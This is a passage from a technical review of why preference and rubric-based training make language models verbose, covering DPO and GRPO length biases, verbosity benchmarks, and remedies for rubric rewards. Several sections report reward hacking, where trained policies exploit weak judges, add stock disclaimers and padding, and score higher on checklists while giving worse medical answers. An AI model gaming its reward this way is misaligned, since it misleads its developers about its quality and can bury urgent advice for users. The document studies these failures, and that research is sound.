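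An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the difference in implicit reward between the chosen answer w and the rejected answer l in this form:

$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)}$$

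T_w and T_l are the answers' lengths in tokens, and each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. Training minimises −ln σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it increases Δ. A longer answer contributes more terms to the sum.

Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of ending its answer at each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. If training halves that chance, the average length doubles. Each token that continues an answer becomes more probable by a factor of 0.995/0.99, which adds about 0.005 to the sum. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, Δ rises by about β, so the policy reduces its loss just by learning to stop later.

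The same change lowers Δ by the same amount when the rejected answer is 200 tokens longer. In this toy case, the sum makes DPO sensitive to length, but the direction of the effect depends on the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise states that the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen answers are systematically longer.

Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO adds a bias of its own. They argue that pairs with a longer chosen answer get an inflated Δ and so contribute more to training, while good short answers count for too little. This is right at the start of training, when Δ is zero for every pair and longer answers add more terms to the gradient. But the gradient is also weighted by σ(−Δ), which shrinks as Δ grows, so an inflated Δ eventually reduces a pair's influence.

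*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives another reason for an asymmetry. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, and the loss is more sensitive to changes in a small probability than in a large one. DPO therefore acts mostly on the longer answer, promoting it if it was chosen and suppressing it if it was rejected, but suppressing it doesn't necessarily make the shorter answer more likely. This argument depends on measuring sensitivity to probabilities. The loss's sensitivity to log-probabilities, which appear in the actual gradient, is equal in size for both answers.

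The experiments do show that DPO performs badly with some length patterns. Lu and colleagues made two training sets of 27,000 pairs from the same source, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 across five benchmarks when trained on the first set. When trained on the second, it averaged 40.6, and its score on a test of following instructions fell to 6. Lu and colleagues then changed DPO to sample equal numbers of tokens from both answers when computing Δ. With this change, the model trained on the second set averaged 49.7, so the short answers had contained useful information that ordinary DPO failed to learn.

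On the full data, ordinary DPO lengthened that model's answers from 262 tokens to 372. Answers from a Llama 3 model that had already gone through preference training barely grew, from 421 tokens to 422. Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO on their three datasets, and answers grew on all of them, though less than with PPO. On WebGPT, answers reached 164 tokens with DPO and 230 with PPO.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of this problem in DPO. It links the problem to the policy moving outside the range of its training data. According to Lu and colleagues, the study found that the policy's answers were almost twice as long as those in the preference pairs. This is much like the toy reward that extrapolates from a 100-word difference to a 1,000-word one.

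DPO can improve answers while lengthening them. Hu and colleagues measured the win rates of Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, first against ordinary GPT-4 answers and then against answers of matched length. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain from DPO fell from 4.7 points to 3.2 when lengths matched. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 8.3 to 7.0, so most of that model's improvement didn't depend on length.

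A simple remedy is to divide each sum by its number of tokens, as a variant called SimPO does with the policy's log-probabilities. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with SimPO gave answers that averaged just 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred reply in the data offered to provide some links, and the model's reply was "Sure!" GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. Lu and colleagues think this may be because GPT-4 had to choose one of the two.

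### Length effects in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use to train reasoning models. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of updates, its objective is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

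Here |o_i| is the length of answer i, ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the advantage Â measures how far the answer's reward is above or below average. The length effect comes from the factor 1/|o_i|, which averages over the tokens in each answer.

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token receives a penalty of 0.005 in the short answer and only 0.0005 in the long one. Lengthening a wrong answer therefore reduces its penalty per token. For right answers the effect reverses, because a short answer's credit is spread over fewer tokens.

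Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on length, but under GRPO the answers kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and by the standard deviation, answers still grew while the reward was rising, but no longer kept growing after it had nearly levelled off. Wrong answers on benchmarks also became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

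Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging caused part of the growth in answer length seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Many people had taken that growth as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, and Liu and colleagues don't deny that this can happen. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their argument with a comparison in which a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than a model trained only on right ones.

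It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance within a GRPO training step, so the effect on length is small, though larger in a related algorithm called GSPO. The balance should also depend on the policy's accuracy, with low accuracy favouring longer answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that one small model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong. That alone doesn't prove the averaging was responsible, since harder problems may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

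Removing the two divisions has a drawback too. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it makes the gradient noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, still recommends the fix when answers keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

Dividing by length helps in DPO but causes problems in GRPO because the two methods compute reward differently. In DPO, the reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer can receive a larger reward. In GRPO, the reward is already fixed for the whole answer, so dividing by length changes how strongly training acts on each token.

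The same division may have affected Singhal and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues found it in the PPO code of five open-source projects, including TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used. But responses from Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness policy didn't get longer, which suggests that the reward mattered more than the division.

### How verbose chatbots are

Borisov and colleagues provide a recent measure in YapBench, their 2026 benchmark of prompts that need only a short reply. Its YapScore is the number of characters in a reply beyond the minimal sufficient answer, leaving out formatting symbols and any hidden reasoning. The benchmark has 60 unclear or nearly empty inputs, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. Borisov and colleagues take the median excess in each category and average the three medians to get a YapIndex. These are some of the results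 for models available at the end of 2025, in characters:

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

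Unclear inputs produced some of the oddest replies. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and a baseball player's shirt number before asking whether the user had a question in mind. A short request for clarification would have been enough. Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the index. It halved DeepSeek V3.2's, tripled Qwen-Plus's and left Claude Opus 4.5's almost unchanged.

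Borisov and colleagues report a slight rise in verbosity with release date, but the correlation is only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. They consider the results consistent with training that favours length, though the benchmark can't identify the cause of any one model's verbosity. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least verbose of all 76, even though OpenAI had used human feedback to train it. Developers can also change verbosity quickly between versions. GLM-4.5 had the highest index in the table, and GLM-4.7, two versions later, had one of the lowest, at 66.

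## Do rubrics replace a preference for length with a preference for coverage?

In medicine, rubrics largely replace a preference for length with a preference for coverage. Training a model on a rubric reward teaches it to cover more of the rubric's points, but judges who don't see the rubric tend to prefer the answers the model gave before training. Results in other fields are mixed, and on research questions two LLM judges gave opposite verdicts.

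A rubric reward is a score based on a checklist. Each prompt has its own criteria, an LLM judge marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still describes a sum or average of this kind as the default. Developers use rubric rewards for open-ended tasks that have no automatic check. For example, they use them to train deep research systems, which search many sources and write long cited reports.

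### Why a checklist should resist padding

Gunjal and colleagues turned to rubrics partly because reward models trained on preference pairs pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Rubrics seem to prevent this because repeating a point doesn't satisfy another criterion, the reward can't rise above 1, and the judge answers narrow questions about the text instead of choosing between two whole answers.

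One of their rubrics is for a chemistry question that asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. Two essential criteria require the right answer (ethanol) and an explanation based on polarity. Three important criteria cover related chemistry, an optional one rewards additional examples or detail, and a "pitfall" criterion covers the mistake of treating the acid as an ionic compound. Filler would not raise the reward, but an unrequested paragraph on another property of boric acid would not lower it unless it made that mistake. When nearly all criteria are met by including something, adding text can raise the reward and will rarely lower it.

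Pitfall criteria are meant to supply the missing penalty. They made up 13% to 15% of the criteria in the two datasets that Gunjal and colleagues built, yet removing them did not change a trained model's score of 37.2% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written checklists. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls were too generic to matter because the language models writing the training rubrics were bad at anticipating mistakes.

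Rubrics did help in other ways. Compared with training on a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10, the best version raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms, and scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7%. Broader coverage could explain some of the HealthBench gain, since that benchmark also uses checklists, but not the gain on the multiple-choice test.

### Higher scores and worse answers

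A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the judges' marks.

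The policy increasingly learned to exploit the weak judge's errors. Among the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge had typically given credit when only half of a two-part requirement was met, or when a passage was on the right topic but never made the required claim.

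A better judge didn't solve the second problem. The panel compared answers from the strong-judge run with answers from the untrained model, meaning the same model before rubric training. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

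| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Results were closer in a parallel run on science questions, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

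Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the rubrics focused too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might be bloated, tangential or subtly wrong.

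The policy's behaviour fits this account. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can satisfy many of those with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. The share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7% on criteria for specific factual statements, which carried about half the total weight.

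This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. When they followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such relationship for absence criteria. They didn't test the effect directly by training on a rubric with a different balance of the two. When they repeated the evaluation on HealthBench, ratings fell less (1.38 points for conciseness and 0.24 overall), which they link to the greater weight its rubrics give to absence criteria. But that weighting can't explain the ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

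Factual correctness fell, but the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false showed no relationship with those criteria. The judges were instructed to base the correctness rating on the number of errors, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medical advice, since a patient could act on any of the false claims, but it puts long answers at a disadvantage.

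### When extra points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal and attributes it to the way the reward adds criteria together. It scores medical answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage score uses detailed criteria written for each conversation, much like those in the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. It measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. After training on an additive rubric reward, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on coverage but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on appropriateness.

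In one test conversation, the user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that any advice to seek emergency care should not get lost in a verbose answer.

Adding up the criteria encourages this because a model can earn the same reward from an easy criterion as from a hard one. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning to recognise an emergency, but reminding someone to drink water takes almost none. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no larger than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

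The same thing can happen with the researcher's two conflicting papers. A rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria. Four are for saying which finding holds up, reporting that the other trial lost a third of its participants, reporting the larger replication, and explaining why these facts settle the matter. Three are for describing how the two studies were done, and three are for covering the field's history, its main methods and neighbouring debates.

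Answer A meets every criterion in the first group and one in each of the other groups. Answer B, a survey, meets every criterion except the verdict and one detail about the studies.

| Group | Criteria | A meets | B meets | A's grouped reward | B's grouped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reasons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| How the studies were done | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
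| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Under the usual sum, B wins by 0.8 to 0.6 although it never says which finding holds up. Tripling the weight of the verdict would only produce a tie, at 8 points out of 12 each. Under conjunctive grouping, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, and A wins by 0.4 to 0.3. The grouped reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

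where G_k is the set of criteria in group k, W_k is their total weight, and q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i. For a penalty criterion, q_i is 1 if the answer avoids the fault. The product is 0 as soon as one criterion in the group fails.

Small changes could erase A's lead. If the first group had three criteria and the background group had four, and B met all four, B would win by 0.4 to 0.3. If A left out one of its reasons, it would score 0. Grouping stops other points in the same group from making up for a missed criterion, but the group scores are still added together. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) suggests instead using a graph of dependencies between criteria, so that an answer gets less credit for a point whose prerequisites it hasn't met.

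### What happened when the scoring changed

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares grouping with several other changes to the same medical training. The next table shows some of the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with length in characters.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive rubric reward | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
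| Additive, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, strongest KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Length alone can't explain the loss of appropriateness, because the grouped reward produced longer answers that were more appropriate. Length may still do harm, since even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The strongest KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy so close to the untrained model that it learned little.

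Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss (8.9 of 28.1 points). The paper's full method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the whole group's reward. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the additive reward and 45.8 with ProRubric.

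All-or-nothing groups don't seem essential. Giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score worked about as well, and so did giving partial credit within each rewritten group. In all of these versions, the judge no longer scored each criterion separately and added up the results.

The untrained model rated high on appropriateness partly because it gave cautious answers that left out many of the detailed requirements, so a user might reasonably accept somewhat less appropriate answers in exchange for better coverage. Judges without a rubric disagreed about which answers were better. Among the comparisons they decided consistently, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers about two thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's about 80% of the time.

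The size of the original fall in appropriateness also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the scores in the table, agrees with physicians on these criteria nearly as well as physicians agree with each other. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. That judge may miss some of the same flaws as the training judge, and so understate the fall.

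One comparison in the paper suggests that the rubrics themselves were useful. Instead of using reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. Picking the best of six answers optimizes against a rubric much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, although the quality of the samples must also have helped. Imitation also lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science by more than five points each.

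### Fields where judges preferred the trained model

Additive rubric training didn't make answers worse in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, then had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won. The last column uses a broader measure of appropriateness, based on whether an answer puts the main request first, suits the user, includes only useful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

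| Field | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so more narrowly in dialogue. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves open why writing improved. One possibility is that a story or essay has more room for added material than an answer to an urgent medical question.

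The disagreement between the judges on science questions matters most for research writing. These questions came from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions and checklists drawn from survey articles. Training raised coverage on the benchmark from 51.8 to 62.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 comparisons and the untrained model's in only 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 151 and the trained model's in 15, with no consistent preference in the rest.

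The judges may have found the same strengths and flaws in the answers but weighed them differently. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the trained answers it had preferred, it found that at most 1% of them included only useful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the clutter. A researcher who needs to know which of two findings holds up would probably prefer the less cluttered answer.

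ProRubric scored 61.1 on ResearchQA's coverage, slightly lower than the additive reward. It tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out niche cases, which is a fault only if the reader wanted every case.

### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

These two explanations overlap. If the rubric has no penalty for unnecessary text, adding it doesn't lower the score. If the rubric includes a small penalty in the total score, a model can still offset it by meeting other criteria.

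*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has evidence for both. Changing only how the criteria were combined raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, so additive scoring accounts for some of the damage. Keeping the sum but adding a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the asker raised it almost as much, to 34.2. Making both changes, by adding the criterion to ProRubric, raised it to 43.1, as one would expect if both problems were real. However, the added criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so the test is rather favourable to it.

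It also made up a large share of the reward, between a sixth and a third. Ryu, Kim and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea in *Eat Your Precision* (2026). They took medical rubrics from the same collection, which average about 30 criteria each, and added two general criteria requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. When GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, it preferred the resulting model to the untrained one in 4.3% of comparisons, against 3.1% for a model trained with the standard reward. Increasing the weight of the existing absence criteria raised the figure only to 8.5%. Adding two criteria to a list of about 30 probably changed the reward too little to affect what the policy learned.

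Ryu and colleagues describe the usual rubric score as recall, the share of wanted content that an answer contains. Their remedy adds precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

P is precision, R is recall, and a β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. With β at 1, an answer with recall of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5, even though the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.5 for both answers.

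With this reward, the medical model won 68.0% of comparisons against the untrained model. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195, and its recall was only about three points lower than with the standard reward. On ResearchQA, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, while recall fell from 64.4 to 58.9. These win rates may overstate the quality of the shorter answers, because GPT-5.4 judged the answers using instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues that penalise long lists with errors.

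Ryu and colleagues also tried an ordinary average of precision and recall. Precision was slightly higher than with the harmonic mean, and recall was about six points lower. So a policy can learn to leave out unnecessary text even when the reward is a sum, as long as the reward penalizes such text enough. On this evidence, the lack of a penalty seems at least as important as the use of a sum.

Precision still depends on what the rubric asks for, because a sentence counts as necessary if it helps meet a criterion. With the ten-criterion rubric above, a paragraph on the field's history would count as necessary even though the researcher doesn't need it.

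Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a language model write bad answers that satisfy every criterion and then revise the rubric to catch them. In one of their examples, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 tests. This could help with faults that a model can identify in advance, but a rubric writer who believes a good answer needs background would have no reason to remove criteria that reward it.

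### Rubric dropout

A third remedy makes the rubric less predictable. Many criteria are general ones that appear in thousands of rubrics, such as a requirement that the answer be well organised. If every answer earns reward for this, a policy can learn to open with a bulleted summary whatever the question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step:

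$$r_S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

Here S is the random set of criteria kept at that step, and w_j and c_j are the weights and marks from the ordinary rubric reward. S always contains at least three criteria. All answers to a prompt share the same S within a step, because GRPO compares them with each other. A shortcut that satisfies one general criterion then earns reward only when that criterion is in S.

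Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models and, every 20 steps, scored them with both the training judge and a stronger one on prompts and rubrics from other datasets. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores stayed high. The next table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
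|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. Dropout had little effect on the best scores but slowed the later decline, especially on ResearchQA. On ResearchQA, the gains were largest on criteria that required comparisons, limitations or impact. At the end of training, the model without dropout met 41.9% of the comparison criteria, against 55.9% for the model trained with half of each rubric dropped. The model without dropout had also started to write repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its late answers to science prompts reached the length limit.

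Even with dropout, the ResearchQA score fell more than 12 points from its best. A developer who stopped training near step 200 would have avoided most of the decline in either case, but would have needed the stronger judge to know when to stop. Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical task gave a slightly worse score late in training than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to define a good answer.

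Some rubrics repeat a requirement several times in different words. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which raised the larger model's late scores by another 0.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA.

Dropout does little to change the effect of additive scoring. In the ten-criterion example, removing a random half of the rubric leaves the average score at 0.8 for the survey (B) and 0.6 for the direct answer (A), so the survey still usually wins. The stronger judge in these experiments also scored answers against a rubric, which makes it good at catching criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as met. But it would still give credit for a history of the field whenever the rubric included one as a criterion.

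## How does this show in research reports and literature syntheses?

AI-written research reports are often several times longer than the question needs, and much of the extra text is background or repetition. They tend to be better at covering a topic than at picking out what matters to the person who asked. Training rewards probably contribute, but the evidence is much clearer for open systems, whose developers publish their rewards, than for commercial ones.

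### How developers reward open deep research systems

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, give the full reward for an 8-billion-parameter model that searches, reads and writes cited reports. It combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

An LLM judge marks about seven criteria from 0 to 4, and the rubric score is the weighted average of these marks. The format score depends on whether the output has the expected parts, such as a marked answer and inline citations. The citation score depends mainly on whether the sources support the report's claims, and slightly on how many sources the report cites and how evenly it spreads them. The search score rises with the number of tool calls (searches and page visits), up to six calls.

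Each of these could pay for apparent thoroughness, though by different amounts. With seven equally weighted criteria, the formula gives these gains:

| Change | Gain in total reward |
|---|---|
| Six tool calls instead of one | 0.083 |
| One more criterion fully met | 0.071 |
| Some inline citations instead of none (format score only) | 0.040 |
| Ten well-cited background claims added to ten claims that average 0.7 for citation support | 0.018 |
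| Six sources cited instead of one | 0.013 |

Adding background claims raises the citation score because the score is an average over every claim in the report, so easy, well-sourced statements offset poorly supported ones. Even a transition sentence that needs no citation gets a perfect score. The gain is small, but GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group, so a small difference can matter when the reports are otherwise about equal.

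The reward also partly protects against empty thoroughness. A report earns nothing extra for a seventh source or a seventh tool call. For factual criteria, the judge is instructed not to reward "merely mentioning related topics", and a citation to a page that doesn't support the claim lowers the score. But nothing lowers the reward for a true, well-cited paragraph that the reader has no use for. No criterion has a negative weight, no term measures length, and Zhu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

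To create each rubric, a language model first splits a topic into a tree of about 55 sub-questions, each with supporting documents. It then picks about five of the most specific ones, covering distinct aspects, and writes both the training question and the rubric from them. The rubric therefore covers only what the question asks for and doesn't reward unrequested background. But every training question has several parts, so the policy could learn to write broad reports even for narrow questions. This would be a kind of goal misgeneralisation, which a better rubric wouldn't fix.

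DR Tulu, an earlier open system of the same size, uses rubrics that change during training. According to Zhu and colleagues, its developers derive new criteria from the reports the policy is currently writing. This should make the rubrics harder to exploit than a fixed list, because a new criterion can target a fault that has only just appeared. It could also lead reports to cover more topics. If one report introduces a new topic and that topic becomes a criterion, later reports have to include it too.

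Both systems improved with reinforcement learning, but not equally in every respect. DeepResearch Bench is a set of 100 demanding research tasks. An LLM judge scores each report against a reference report, and a score of 50 means the two are equal in quality. In the table, "before" refers to the model that had learned to imitate sample reports but had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

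| Model | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric-8B, before | 33.8 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 40.1 |
| DeepRubric-8B, after | 41.7 | 41.8 | 48.4 | 42.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B, before | 36.3 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 39.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B, after | 41.7 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 41.3 |

Readability rose least in both models, by about two points, while comprehensiveness rose by five to eight. One would expect this from a reward based mainly on content. The reports became fuller without becoming harder to read, though the scores don't show whether they also became longer.

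### Report length and scores

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the length of commercial reports. They gave three deep research products 101 prompts and scored the reports against 2,593 criteria written by people.

| System | Mean words | Shortest | Longest | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 2,909 | 14,640 | 67.7% |
| OpenAI | 6,270 | 1,328 | 18,824 | 66.4% |
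| Perplexity | 1,829 | 128 | 7,352 | 56.6% |

Perplexity's reports scored more than four fifths as high as Gemini's with a quarter of the words. Gemini's reports averaged 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, while Perplexity's averaged 31, 90% of them accurate. A Gemini report therefore has about three times as many accurate citations, but also about 21 inaccurate ones instead of 3.

Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports tended to score higher within each system. The correlation was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, and lower for Perplexity. Length therefore accounts for at most 8% of the variation in scores, and the correlation could have several causes.

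The judge used by Sharma and colleagues may give text higher scores for being long. It marks one criterion at a time, which should limit this effect, but they don't rule it out. A long report has more passages that the judge could wrongly count as the required content.

Longer reports may also in fact meet more criteria, because checklists tend to reward coverage. Some of these criteria concern things the user didn't ask for. In one of Sharma and colleagues' illustrations, a good explanation of a medical treatment also mentions side effects or costs "even if not requested", which most patients would want. But by the same principle, an answer to the researcher with two conflicting papers could earn credit for including a history of the field. The benchmark has negative criteria for faults such as verbosity and tangents, but these evidently didn't cancel the advantage of length.

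When a study compares different systems, a third possibility is that more capable models write more and also answer better, without the extra length improving the answers. Differences in capability can't explain a correlation within one system, but differences between prompts might. A system may find plenty of sources on a popular topic, write a longer report and meet more criteria because the topic was easy. Sharma and colleagues say that separating judge bias from coverage would take an experiment that varies length while holding the information constant.

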